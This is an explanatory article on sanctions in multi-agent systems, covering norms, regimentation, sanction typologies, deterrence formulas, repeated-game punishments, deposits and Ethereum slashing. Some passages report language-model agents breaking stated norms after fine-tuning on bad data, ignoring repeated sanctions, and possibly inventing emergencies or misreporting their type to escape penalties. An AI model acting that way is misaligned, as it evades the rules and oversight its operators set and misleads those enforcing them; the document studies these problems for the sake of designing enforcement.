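# Sanctions for artificial agents: fines, reputation loss, exclusion and graduated penalties

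## Norms, violations and the kinds of sanction

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, often together with people, that act with some independence in a shared environment. Examples include bidding programs on an electronic market and controllers that compete for a building's heat and power. Where the members' interests conflict, designers commonly write norms, which are rules about what agents must, may or must not do. Agents are able to break these rules. A sanction is a reaction to a violation of a norm, or to compliance with it, meant to promote compliance. Rewards therefore count as sanctions, but computer scientists mostly write about penalties, and "sanction" on its own usually means a penalty.

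Sanctions matter most in open systems. In *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, Artikis and Pitt (2008) call a system open if outsiders do not know how its members work internally, the members do not necessarily share a notion of overall benefit, and nobody can predict their behaviour. Other writers reserve the word for systems that agents can enter and leave at will. Artikis and Pitt do not require this, though it greatly affects how severe a penalty expulsion is. The members of an open system come from different developers with conflicting goals, so some will break the rules because of a fault and others because they benefit from it.

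Agents do not always follow the rules they are given. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three settings with agents that run on large language models: marketers posting on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake. Every agent's instructions stated the norms and told it to comply. To obtain unreliable agents, Ye and Steinhardt trained one model further on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to the three settings, and trained a control model on good advice and secure code. The agents with the bad training broke the norms at substantially higher rates. Half the agents in each simulation were bad by design, so the experiment does not estimate how many a real market would contain. But it does show that stating a rule is not enough, and that violations can result from training that the market's operator never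 sees. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, reaches the same conclusion about buildings where several vendors' agents act for landlords, tenants and utilities: benevolence cannot govern the agents, so somebody has to design the rules.

### A shared pool with a quota

Suppose a group of agents draws every round on a shared pool, such as water or computing time on a cluster. The pool is a common-pool resource, meaning that users are hard to exclude and whatever one of them takes reduces what is left. A norm gives each agent a quota per round. Each time an agent exceeds its quota, it gains 10 units more than it would have by complying, and the whole group bears the loss to the pool.

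Two probabilities describe how well the group polices the quota. The detection probability, p, is the chance that somebody notices a violation and a sanction follows. The false-positive probability, q, is the chance of a sanction on an agent that kept to its quota. Deterrence means preventing violations by making agents expect to lose more than they gain, so it depends on p and on the size of the penalty relative to those 10 units.

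The effect of a delayed penalty depends on the agent's patience, which is measured by its discount factor. This is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With a factor of 0.9, 10 units in the next round count as 9 now, and 10 units in the round after that count as 8.1. A suspension that starts in the next round will hardly matter to an agent with a factor close to 0. This assumes that the agent calculates its best choice. A boundedly rational agent learns by trial, follows rules of thumb or makes errors, so it may keep overdrawing under a penalty that would stop a calculating agent at once.

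Researchers now study similar situations with language models. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), five agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish and can be emptied by overfishing. They write their own laws, which can penalise excessive catches, move resources between members or remove a member. Penalties have no effect unless the group adopts them, and these agents drafted laws that would have saved the group but then voted them down.

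### Making violations impossible or making them costly

The software that runs the pool could instead refuse any request above the quota. This is regimentation, which means building the system so that agents cannot carry out the forbidden action. Enforcement leaves the violation possible and relies on detecting and sanctioning it. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits the distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, and illustrates it with banking. A bank's software can prevent an account from going into overdraft, but the bank can only forbid a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, and react if it happens, because the cheque is written on paper, outside the system.

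With regimentation, the designer doesn't have to detect violations or decide how large penalties should be, and the agents don't have to care about penalties. That last advantage matters a lot in an open system because, as Ghoroghi observes, institutional sanctions work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. Regimentation looks like the better choice where every action passes through the operator's own software and no exception is worth allowing.

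Those conditions often fail. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, mention the norm that readers return library books within two weeks, which no library can regiment. Such cases are common in commerce. Noriega and colleagues point out that nothing can physically prevent a seller from keeping the money and not shipping the goods. Even a controller that sits between an agent and the physical world has limits. It can block a command that would overheat a room, but a disturbance missing from its model may overheat the room anyway. Ghoroghi therefore thinks a designer can regiment the command but not the temperature.

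In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016) report two forms of regimentation from earlier work by Naftaly Minsky: intercepting the messages an agent sends, and controlling its mental states. An open system rules out the second more or less by definition, since the designer has no access to the agents' internals.

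There is also a case for leaving violations possible even where regimentation would work. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that people can write constraints that fit every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments. Elsewhere, a responsible agent will sometimes have to break a rule. Their examples include a driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency, and a robot guide dog that disobeys the command to cross because a car is running the red light. They add that if many agents disobey a norm and can say why, the norm may need reform, and an operator who has regimented it will never find out. They therefore warn against turning every norm into a constraint as soon as an activity becomes digital. Grossi and colleagues argue that policy makers often favour regimentation because agents make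 mistakes, but that policy makers are bounded reasoners too, and a regimented mistake binds everybody.

Grossi and colleagues also describe an option in between, where the system lets the action happen, checks afterwards whether it was allowed, and undoes it if not. To enforce a rule against throwing a six with a die, regimentation would have to ban all throws, whereas a check after the throw cancels only the sixes. The pool's operator could likewise let every withdrawal through and take back any excess at the end of the round. But then an agent risks nothing by overdrawing, because at worst it keeps its quota. To deter overdrawing, the operator has to take more than the excess.

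### Six ways to tell sanctions apart

Nardin and colleagues reviewed how computer scientists, lawyers, sociologists and psychologists use the word "sanction" and drew up a typology with six dimensions. They define a sanction as a reaction intended mainly to bring about compliance, which excludes consequences that nobody imposes. For example, an agent that overdraws from a shared pool has not been sanctioned if it goes short the next month only because the pool has shrunk.

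Purpose is the dimension with the longest history. The legal theories that Nardin and colleagues survey mostly justify penalties by their effects. Deterrence discourages the violator, or others who see it punished, from future violations. Incapacitation prevents violations by temporarily or permanently removing the agent's means to commit them. Reform makes the violator less likely to offend again, for instance by ordering an energy company to train its staff. Retribution fits the penalty to the seriousness of the wrong, whatever the effect on later behaviour. In the pool, a retributive fine depends on how much the overdraft harmed the others, while a deterrent fine depends on the 10 units the violator gained and its chance of going unpunished.

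The typology lists five purposes: punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance and enablement. Punishment here means a penalty meant to prevent future violations, so it corresponds to deterrence. Guidance means telling the target how to comply, which roughly corresponds to reform, and enablement means giving it the opportunity or the means. Retribution is not on the list, which is consistent with a definition that makes compliance the aim. Nardin and colleagues cite experiments by Kevin Carlsmith in which participants preferred deterrence when making laws but mainly followed retribution when sentencing. An operator who lets people or language models decide individual cases should probably not assume that they will apply a deterrent scheme as intended.

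The issuer of a sanction may be formal (a recognised authority such as a regulator or trading platform) or informal (other members acting on their own account). A sanction's polarity may be positive (a reward) or negative (a penalty).

Locus and mode are easy to confuse. Locus is who receives the sanction. If agent A tells agent B that agent C is unreliable, C is the target but B is the receiver, and the sanction is other-directed because A has sent it to another agent. If A only lowers its own trust in C, A is both sender and receiver, so the sanction is self-directed even though it concerns C. Mode is how the sanction reaches the target. A fine is direct because it affects C at once, while gossip is indirect because it affects C only when B later refuses to deal with it.

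Discernability, finally, is whether the target is bound to notice the sanction. A company knows when it has been fined, but if its customers complain to one another, it may only see its sales fall. Nardin and colleagues note that a target cannot easily connect such a sanction with the action that caused it. This is a serious handicap for an agent that learns by trial and error, because it must make that connection to learn anything.

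The typology sorts four common penalties as follows.

| Penalty | Purpose | Issuer | Locus | Mode | Polarity | Discernability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Punishment | Formal | Other-directed | Direct | Negative | Noticeable |
| Bad rating | Punishment | Informal | Other-directed | Indirect | Negative | Unnoticeable |
| Suspension | Incapacitation | Formal | Other-directed | Direct | Negative | Noticeable |
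| Expulsion by the operator | Incapacitation | Formal | Other-directed | Direct | Negative | Noticeable |

The entries for the fine, the rating and the suspension come from Nardin and colleagues' example of an electricity market. After a power cut, a regulator fines the energy provider 1 to 5% of its monthly profit, customers spread bad evaluations of the broker that sold them the power, and the regulator bars the broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days. Nardin and colleagues do not classify expulsion, so its entries apply their definitions to it. Their typology limits incapacitation to a bounded period, but they also report an older legal sense that covers permanent measures. Permanent expulsion still differs from regimentation, because it stops one agent after a violation, while regimentation prevents all agents from committing the violation at all.

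Some of these entries depend on the platform. A rating is noticeable if the rated agent can read it on its own profile, and a score is arguably formal if the operator computes and publishes it. The classification of expulsion changes more if the members carry it out by refusing to deal with the violator. The nearest case in the electricity market is a customer who switches to another broker, which Nardin and colleagues class as an informal punishment.

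Suspension and expulsion have identical rows because none of the six dimensions records how severe a sanction is or how long it lasts. Richard Morris had included severity, from light to heavy, in a 1956 sociological classification. Any scheme of graduated sanctions, in which penalties start low and rise with the number or seriousness of an agent's violations, needs that information in addition to the typology.

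The difference between punishment and incapacitation matters in practice. A fine works only on an agent that wants to keep its units, while suspension prevents any agent from overdrawing the pool. Slavkovik and colleagues describe an owner whose driverless car always speeds because the owner wants to show the world that fines do not matter to the rich. Another fine would do little to stop the speeding, but taking the car off the road would end it.

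### From detecting a violation to revising the norm

Nardin and colleagues build on a model by Tina Balke and Daniel Villatoro that divides sanctioning into four stages: detecting the violation, determining the sanction, applying it, and assimilation, which checks whether the sanction worked. They add five capabilities (detector, evaluator, executor, controller and legislator) and two stores of information. De Jure holds the norms, the available sanctions and the links between them, while De Facto holds the history of violations observed and sanctions applied. One central authority may have all five capabilities, or many agents may divide them among themselves.

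In the pool, the detector compares each withdrawal with the quota in De Jure. It will miss some violations because large systems are only partly observable, so p is normally below 1. There may be too many participants to watch, the record may not show who acted, or the relevant messages may be confidential. Misidentifying who acted is also one source of false positives.

The evaluator then uses both stores to decide whether to impose a sanction and which one. Nardin and colleagues insist that it may also do nothing. In their example, three neighbours with solar panels agree to sell their surplus jointly, since the broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour for at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and only $0.02 for less. Mary's panel fails because she neglected its maintenance, and all three get the lower price. John has had good dealings with her and does nothing. Joseph, who has no such experience,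 looks at what others usually do in such a case and tells people that she is unreliable. This latitude suits human neighbours, but its drawback for agents that weigh a penalty before they act is that they cannot tell in advance what the penalty will be.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose that the evaluator's choice depend on the reason for the violation. Ordinary self-interested violations get a sanction, and justified exceptions get a waiver. An agent that openly breaks a norm to get it changed also gets a sanction, but the institution logs the case as a signal for reform. A troll, which breaks norms to be seen breaking them, gets a sanction, and its violations do not count toward reform. The researchers developed the scheme analytically and did not test it in a running system. Much of it depends on the reasons agents give, and an agent facing a fine has a strong incentive to invent an emergency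 to avoid it.

The executor carries out the decision. If it is a different agent from the evaluator, it may fail to do so. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) includes a small program that handles this case. An agent called Alice has three seconds to reach a goal. If she misses the deadline and is not in an emergency, the program creates a fine, and a second agent, Bob, has two seconds to collect it. If Bob fails, the sanction is his removal from the system. Bob's duty to punish is therefore also a norm backed by a sanction, though the program does not specify who would remove him.

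After that the controller records the sanction in De Facto and watches what the target does next. If agents that have paid the fine overdraw the pool as often as before, the fine is not working, and the legislator can change the penalty or the norm itself in De Jure. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes a road 10 kilometres long with a speed limit of 15 kilometres per hour and a €10,000 fine for speeding. The operator wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that keeps to the limit needs 40. Possible remedies include raising the limit to 20 kilometres per hour, which cuts the journey to 30 minutes, and lowering the fine to €5 so that more drivers break the limit. Raising the limit is surely the better remedy, since under the €5 fine every car that still obeys will be on the road too long.

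## When a penalty outweighs the gain from a violation

A calculating agent will break a norm when it expects to gain more than it loses. Jeremy Bentham analysed crime in these terms in 1789, but economists mostly neglected the subject until Gary Becker published an article on it in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that article, models a person as committing an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In this model, offenders have the same basic motivation as everybody else and differ only in their benefits and costs, so the theory is easy to apply to software.

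Let g be the agent's gain from a violation, p the probability of detection and S the penalty. A violation brings the agent g − pS on average, and compliance brings 0. An agent that cares only about its average payoff therefore complies if S ≥ g/p. (If S = g/p, the agent is indifferent, and economists usually assume that it complies.) In the pool, an overdraft brings 10 units and the operator penalises one overdraft in four, so the penalty must be at least 40 units.

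Those 40 units include whatever the operator takes back. If the operator cancels the excess of 10, it must still charge another 30, because the agent keeps the excess the other three times. The penalty need not be money. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies the same logic to deductions from a learning algorithm's reward and to restrictions on what a language-model agent may do.

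Li, Liu and Tu (2026) derive the same condition for shared resources in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*. Their g is the difference between what a user earns by overusing the resource and what it earns when everyone shows restraint. They point out that frequent monitoring lets a group use lighter penalties, because the condition multiplies p by S.

### Penalties on agents that complied

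Suppose the operator also penalises some agents that kept to their quota. Complying is then worth −qS instead of 0, where q is the false-positive probability, and the agent complies if −qS ≥ g − pS. Rearranging gives

S ≥ g/(p − q).

With q = 0.05, the penalty in the pool has to rise from 40 to 50. False positives increase total punishment but weaken deterrence, because an agent cannot avoid them by complying. If q is as large as p, no penalty will deter violations.

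*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) reaches this result by separating inspection from judgment. If the operator inspects 30% of withdrawals and wrongly judges one in six of both the overdrafts and the honest withdrawals it inspects, it penalises 25% of overdrafts and 5% of honest withdrawals, the values used above. In general, p − q equals the inspection rate multiplied by 1 − εA − εC, where εA is the chance of acquitting a guilty agent and εC the chance of convicting an innocent one. An increase in either error rate therefore reduces deterrence by the same amount, so an operator interested only in deterrence should correct whichever error is easier to reduce.

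At a penalty of 50, each honest agent loses an average of 2.5 units per round to mistaken penalties. If q were 0.2, the penalty would have to be 200, and an honest agent would lose an average of 40 units per round, four times the gain from an overdraft. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in an activity at all, so honest agents might well leave the pool if they are free to.

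Two papers from 2026 use the same ratio in designs for automated systems. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* divides a "temptation gap", which corresponds to g, by a "detection gap", which corresponds to p − q. The violation with the highest ratio across all situations is the hardest to deter. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* applies a similar calculation to agents that misreport their type, and concludes that the most worrying lie is the one with the largest gain per unit of detection probability, whatever its absolute gain. An agent in the pool might gain only 4 units by tampering with its meter, but if the operator detects such tampering one time in twenty, the penalty must be 80, twice what an overdraft requires when there are no false positives.

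### Rare detection and very high penalties

Detecting violations costs money, but raising a fine costs almost nothing. A penalty of 40 with a detection probability of p = 0.25 and a penalty of 1,000 with p = 0.01 both cost a violator 10 units on average, but the second needs only a twenty-fifth of the inspections. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages, society loses least by lowering p almost to zero and raising the punishment to match.

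Becker did not recommend combining a very low probability of conviction with a very severe punishment for actual criminals, because the evidence suggested that they like risk. Studies of seven felonies in the United States had found that the number of offences usually responds more to a percentage rise in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment. In Becker's model, only people who like risk respond this way, and the best policy for them combines a moderate probability with a moderate punishment. A program that maximises its expected payoff is risk-neutral by construction, so Becker's extreme result applies better to it than to people.

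The right fine also depends on what the enforcer wants. Becker, like Polinsky and Shavell, counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, so in their view a violation should go ahead if the gain exceeds the harm. The ideal fine is then h/p, where h is the harm. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubts that society places any value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. For the pool, the choice of fine presumably depends on whether the operator wants to stop agents from exceeding the quota or to let them exceed it if they pay.

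**Limited wealth.** An agent cannot pay a penalty larger than its wealth w, so deterrence requires p − q ≥ g/w. An agent with 100 units cannot be deterred once p − q falls below 0.1. When detection is very rare, according to *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, the designer has to improve verification or accept a risk that no financial guarantee can cover. When employees cannot pay their fines in full, Polinsky and Shavell recommend charging the employer at least the remainder. The owner of a software agent is in much the same position as the employer.

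A larger penalty, S, may lower the probability of punishment, p, which so far has not depended on S. Polinsky and Shavell cite work suggesting that juries convict less readily when the penalty is severe, and that offenders try harder to avoid detection. Monitors may also respond by watching less. Li and colleagues describe a model by Weissing and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom in which an upstream farmer can steal irrigation water and a downstream farmer can pay to keep watch. Typically both end up randomising. The upstream farmer randomises only if the expected fine equals the value of the water, so when the fine rises, the downstream farmer watches less. The theft rate does not change, because it depends on the cost of watching and the reward for catching a thief.

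A risk-averse agent suffers more from a large, rare penalty than from a certain loss of the same expected size. Suppose an agent owns 100 units and values its wealth by the square root. With p = 0.1, a penalty of 79 will keep it from taking 10 units, whereas a risk-neutral agent would need a penalty of 100. Risk aversion thus makes high penalties more effective. Polinsky and Shavell object only that these penalties impose risk on those who offend anyway and those fined by mistake, which makes them worse off and benefits nobody. The best fine is then generally below the maximum, with more detection to compensate. This matters less for a program that maximises its average payoff, though its owner may fear a ruinous fine as much as anyone.

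Polinsky and Shavell show that false positives alone do not rule out extreme penalties when agents are risk-neutral, because an operator who inspects less also makes fewer mistakes. If the operator cuts inspections until the chance of penalizing a violation, p, is 0.1, then the chance of penalizing an honest agent, q, falls to 0.02. The penalty rises to 125, and an honest agent still loses 2.5 units per round. This argument holds only if q falls along with p. If the false positives come from somewhere else, such as malicious complaints by competitors, q stays at 0.05, the penalty has to be 200, and an honest agent loses 10 units per round.

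### Small violations and large ones

Stigler objected that extreme penalties give people who offend anyway no reason to limit the harm they do. A thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. Under what economists call marginal deterrence, a worse violation carries a higher expected penalty than a milder one, which gives such people a reason to choose the milder one.

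Suppose an agent with 100 units can overdraw slightly, for a gain of 10, or heavily, for a gain of 30. There are no false positives, the probability of detection p is 0.25, and the operator takes everything the agent owns if it detects either violation. A slight overdraft is then worth 10 − 25 = −15 and a heavy one 30 − 25 = 5, so the agent overdraws heavily. The operator cannot raise the penalty, but it can cut the penalty for a slight overdraft to 16. That makes a slight overdraft worth 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent switches to it.

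The lower penalty also leads some agents to overdraw when they would otherwise have complied. For example, an agent that would gain only 20 from a heavy overdraft would have complied under the flat penalty, which exceeded its gain from either a slight or a heavy overdraft. Now it overdraws slightly. Polinsky and Shavell prove, for a model with two harmful acts, that some reduction is still worthwhile. They start from the fine at which the expected penalty for the lesser act equals its harm. A slightly lower fine leads some people to commit the lesser act, but they gain about as much as they harm others. It also leads others to give up the worse act, which had been causing more harm than they gained from it.

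An operator can also create marginal deterrence by looking harder for the worse violation. In the example, raising the probability of detecting heavy overdrafts from 0.25 to 0.3 would be enough, because the agent's expected loss would then equal its gain of 30. This isn't possible when the same inspection reveals overdrafts of every size. Polinsky and Shavell show that p then has to be high enough to deter the most harmful violations, so the penalties for lesser ones can be well below the maximum.

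Both arguments support penalties that rise with the seriousness of a violation, but not with the number of violations. Raising penalties for repeat violations needs a separate justification, drawn from models of repeat offending. If an agent's second overdraft brings the same gain as its first and the operator is just as likely to detect it, a penalty large enough to deter the first will also deter the second.

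### Retaliation when nobody can impose a fine

In many groups, no member has the authority to fine another, so members can only respond to a violation by behaving differently in later rounds. Suppose two agents share the pool, and each earns 20 units per round if both keep to their quotas. An agent that overdraws gains 10 units and reduces the other's earnings by 15. If only one overdraws, it earns 30 and the other earns 5. If both overdraw, each earns 15. In a single round, each agent earns more by overdrawing whatever the other does, although both earn more if neither overdraws than if both do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

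Under the strategy known as grim trigger, an agent complies until somebody overdraws and then overdraws for ever. Li and colleagues give the condition under which this threat works. With a discount factor δ, complying for ever is worth 20/(1 − δ), and overdrawing now is worth 30 + 15δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

δ ≥ (30 − 20)/(30 − 15) = 2/3.

For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, complying is worth 200 units and overdrawing is worth 165, so it complies. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, complying is worth 40 units and overdrawing is worth 45, so it overdraws.

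Grim trigger fails when agents misread what happened. Li and colleagues observe that a natural fluctuation in the resource can look like a violation and end cooperation permanently. If the agents misread 5% of honest rounds, cooperation has an 8% chance of lasting 50 rounds, even if neither agent cheats.

A better response to such errors is to retaliate for a limited time. *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1982) studies cartels whose members see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a member has sold too much, or only that demand is weak. In the model, a sufficiently low price starts a price war of fixed length, after which the cartel resumes. No firm cheats in equilibrium, and every firm knows this, but they must still fight the price wars because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

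Suppose the two agents rely on the pool's water level to detect overdrawing. A low level raises an alarm with probability 0.9 if somebody has overdrawn and 0.05 if nobody has, and after an alarm both agents overdraw for a fixed number of rounds. The penalty S is now the future income that an agent loses through an alarm. By the earlier inequality, S must still be at least 10/(0.9 − 0.05), or about 11.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent loses 10.9 units over three rounds of retaliation, which is slightly too little, and 13.4 over four, which is enough. With four rounds, cooperation is worth 193 units to each agent, compared with 184 under permanent retaliation and 200 without false alarms.

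Even under permanent retaliation, an agent loses only about 31 units. If the water level were as unreliable as the operator's inspections, with p = 0.25 and q = 0.05, deterrence would require a loss of 50, so the agents would need a penalty from outside the game, such as a fine.

### Punishing only the violator

When both agents overdraw in retaliation, the victim suffers as much as the violator. If they can see who broke the rule, they can penalize the violator alone. For example, the violator might have to keep to its quota for three rounds while the other overdraws, so the violator earns 5 per round and the other earns 30. But the violator has no immediate reason to accept this, since it would earn 15 by overdrawing as well.

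Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, offers a simple solution, which is to restart the punishment whenever a violator resists it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violator that accepts its three rounds of punishment can expect 159.4 units in total. If it resists once, it gets 15 now and then faces all three rounds, for a total of 158.4, so it does better by accepting. With a fourth round it would resist, because accepting would be worth 148.4 and resisting 148.6.

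Abreu showed that agents never need anything more elaborate. In a perfect equilibrium, no player would gain by deviating at any point, even during a punishment. Any course of play that such an equilibrium can sustain can also be sustained with a single punishment for each player, which follows every deviation by that player, including a deviation from a punishment already under way. Abreu calls a set of these punishments an optimal penal code if it gives each violator the worst payoff possible in any perfect equilibrium. In the pool, that payoff is 150 units, the value to an agent of overdrawing for ever while the other agent does the same. The three-round punishment is milder than the optimal code, but it deters overdrawing, and the victim profits from the punishment.

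Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) found a similarly simple result for games where the players' circumstances change, monitoring may be imperfect and players can pay one another voluntarily. Players can reach every payoff sustainable with public information through stable behaviour backed by punishments that start harshly and then ease.

According to Abreu, players who discount the future have no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". This seems to contradict Stigler because the two assume different things about who offends. In Abreu's equilibria everybody complies, so the penalty that stops the largest violation can also be used for the smallest without doing extra harm. Stigler assumes that some people offend regardless and some innocent people are punished. An open system has faulty agents and imperfect monitoring, so it surely resembles Stigler's case more closely.

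### Testing whether compliance is an equilibrium

Researchers on normative multi-agent systems approach the same problem through formal models of the environment. Dell'Anna and colleagues use a transition system, a set of states and the possible moves between them, in which each path is one possible history. Their norms have four parts: a condition that activates the norm, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. In the pool example, the norm would apply while a round is open, prohibit withdrawals above the quota, expire when the round closes and carry a fine. Regimentation removes the paths that violate the norm, while changing the fine alters only how attractive those paths are.

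To predict which path the agents will take, a designer also needs to know what they want. Bulling and Dastani include these preferences in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested choices produce a desired outcome. Their norms combine rules that specify which states count as violations, such as a parked car whose driver has not paid, with rules that link each violation to a sanction, such as a fine of 50 euros. Each agent's preferences are a list of conditions on histories, each with a utility. The designer specifies which behaviour is desirable for every possible combination of the agents' preferences.

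The test is whether the agents, acting on their preferences, will produce that behaviour once the sanctions are in place. Bulling and Dastani mostly use the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The norms pass if the agents produce the desired behaviour in every Nash equilibrium. The table applies this test to a single round of the two-agent pool, with a penalty of 60, p = 0.25 and q = 0.05. Each cell gives A's average payoff, then B's.

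| | B complies | B overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the sanction** | | |
| A complies | 20, 20 | 5, 30 |
| A overdraws | 30, 5 | 15, 15 |
| **With the sanction** | | |
| A complies | 17, 17 | 2, 15 |
| A overdraws | 15, 2 | 0, 0 |

The sanction reduces an agent's payoff by 15 units on average if it overdraws and by 3 if it complies. Without the sanction, the only equilibrium is for both agents to overdraw. The sanction makes complying better whatever the other agent does, so the only equilibrium is for both to comply. Each then earns 17, more than the 15 they would earn without enforcement but less than the 20 they would earn if there were no false positives.

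A much larger penalty would also produce compliance, but above 100 units the false positives would leave both agents worse off than if nobody enforced the quota. The operator could avoid this by returning the fines to the members, provided that each agent's share does not depend on whether it overdrew.

The test is demanding because it requires every equilibrium to be good. Grim trigger would fail it, because two agents that always overdraw are also in equilibrium, since neither can gain by complying alone. But the formal models leave out much of what makes enforcement difficult. Both Dell'Anna and colleagues and Bulling and Dastani assume that the system detects every violation, so p is 1 and q is 0. A designer who wants to allow for errors has to build them into the payoffs, as in the table.

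The test can also take a great deal of computation. To approve a set of norms, a program must check that no undesirable combination of strategies is an equilibrium, which involves searching through the combinations and every agent's possible deviations from each one. Bulling and Dastani prove that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a classification of problems in which the NP-complete ones are at the first level. Deciding whether any suitable set of norms exists is complete for the third level. Bulling and Dastani (2016) later extended this work in *Norm-based mechanism design* and proposed a language in which developers can write and run such environments.

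Bulling and Dastani also suggest representing agents that do not respond to sanctions by leaving anything a sanction changes out of their preferences. No value of S will deter such an agent, and some language-model agents seem to behave this way. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent received 54 of the study's 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes.

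## Setting and adjusting fines

An operator that catches one overdraft in four needs a penalty of 40 units to protect the pool. To charge it as a fine, the operator has to define what counts as one violation, set the amount and collect it from an agent that may refuse to pay.

The definition of a violation can matter as much as the size of the fine. In one traffic simulation discussed below, cars circle a ring road, and a car that has been fined for speeding can keep speeding for the rest of the lap without another fine. The pool's operator would create the same loophole by charging at most one fine per day for breaking a quota that applies to each round.

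In *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework*, Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira distinguish two payments that a violator may owe. The first, usually specified in the contract, compensates the victim. For example, a seller who fails to deliver returns the price plus 10%. The second is a fine that the institution adds to discourage future violations. A calculating violator considers only the total, so a contract that already provides generous compensation needs a smaller fine.

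Collecting the money is harder. *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) classifies sanctions by who acts. Active sanctions are actions the violator must take, such as paying a fine, and passive sanctions are actions the enforcer may take, such as lowering the violator's reputation or revoking a permission. In the paper's example, a Dutch auction, the auctioneer keeps lowering the price until somebody accepts it. An auctioneer who is late with the next price must pay a fine within a set time, and the auction software may announce the price instead and lower the auctioneer's reputation.

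A fine of this kind is a new obligation, and the auctioneer can break it as it broke the first. The model classes the violation as "extinguished" if the auctioneer pays on time and "irrecoverable" if it doesn't. A designer can add a further sanction for non-payment, but an agent may defy that one too, so the designer has to end the chain at some point.

A fine can achieve less if the agent can refuse to pay it. Suppose an agent that ignores its fine of 40 loses only some reputation, worth 15 units to it. It will refuse to pay, so it loses 15 units for each detected overdraft. With a detection probability of 0.25, it loses an average of 3.75 units per overdraft and gains 10. Raising the fine to 400 would make no difference, because the agent would still refuse to pay.

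Fornara and Colombetti have the system itself apply some sanctions, modelling it as a special agent that can only follow its specification. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira assume that agents pay a deposit on entry, which the institution controls. Agents can then still break the norm, which relies on enforcement, but they can't avoid the fine because its payment is regimented. An operator that pays out the agents' earnings can get the same result without a deposit by deducting fines from the next payment.

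### Agents that cannot pay

Suppose an agent has only 30 units when its fine falls due. If the chance of being fined is p = 0.25, an overdraft costs the agent at most 7.5 units on average. The agent gains 10 units from the overdraft, so no fine will deter it.

The operator can inspect more often. If it takes all 30 units after every detected overdraft, the agent complies once 30p is at least 10, so the detection probability p must be at least one third. Alternatively, the operator can keep p at 0.25 and admit only agents that have deposited 40 units. With a false-positive probability of 0.05, the first option requires p to be at least 0.38, and the second requires a deposit of 50 units.

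Since this agent has only 30 units, its owner could supply the other 10, or the operator could withhold the first 10 the agent earns. The deposit must also be full whenever the agent can overdraw. An agent that has just forfeited its 40 units has nothing left to lose, so the operator shouldn't let it draw on the pool again until somebody has replaced them.

Deposits also burden honest agents. If an agent could earn 1% per round on its capital, a deposit of 40 units costs it 0.4 units per round even if it never breaks a rule. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira point out that higher fines require larger guarantees, and that agents unable to provide them will stay away.

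Competition authorities face a similar limit. In *Antitrust Enforcement and Marginal Deterrence*, Houba, Motchenkova and Wen (2011) model a cartel under legal principles that include considering bankruptcy when setting fines. They find that this consideration guarantees the cartel abnormal profits. An operator of a software market is better placed because it can require a deposit for entry.

### Slashing on Ethereum

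The blockchain Ethereum applies this idea on a large scale. Computers called validators propose blocks of transactions and vote on them, and each must first deposit at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. According to Ethereum's developer documentation, validators are slashed if they sign two different blocks for the same time slot or cast contradictory votes. Slashing destroys some or all of a validator's deposit and forces the validator to leave.

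Detection is unusually reliable because validators sign their messages, so two contradictory signed messages prove the violation. The validator that puts the proof into a block earns a small reward. The same rules apply to accidental violations and attacks. For example, an operator that runs the same key on two machines, so that one can take over if the other fails, may sign contradictory messages by accident.

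The validator loses a small part of its deposit at once. This used to be 1/32, or 1 ether for a deposit of 32, but the Pectra upgrade of May 2025 cut it to 1/4,096, or about 0.008 ether. The validator then has to wait about 36 days before it can leave, and it loses a little more for the votes it misses. Halfway through this period it pays a correlation penalty, which depends on how much of all the ether on deposit belongs to validators slashed at around the same time. The penalty takes roughly three times that share of the validator's own deposit:

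| Share of all deposits belonging to slashed validators | Correlation penalty on a deposit of 32 ether |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 ether |
| 10% | 9.6 ether |
| One third or more | 32 ether |

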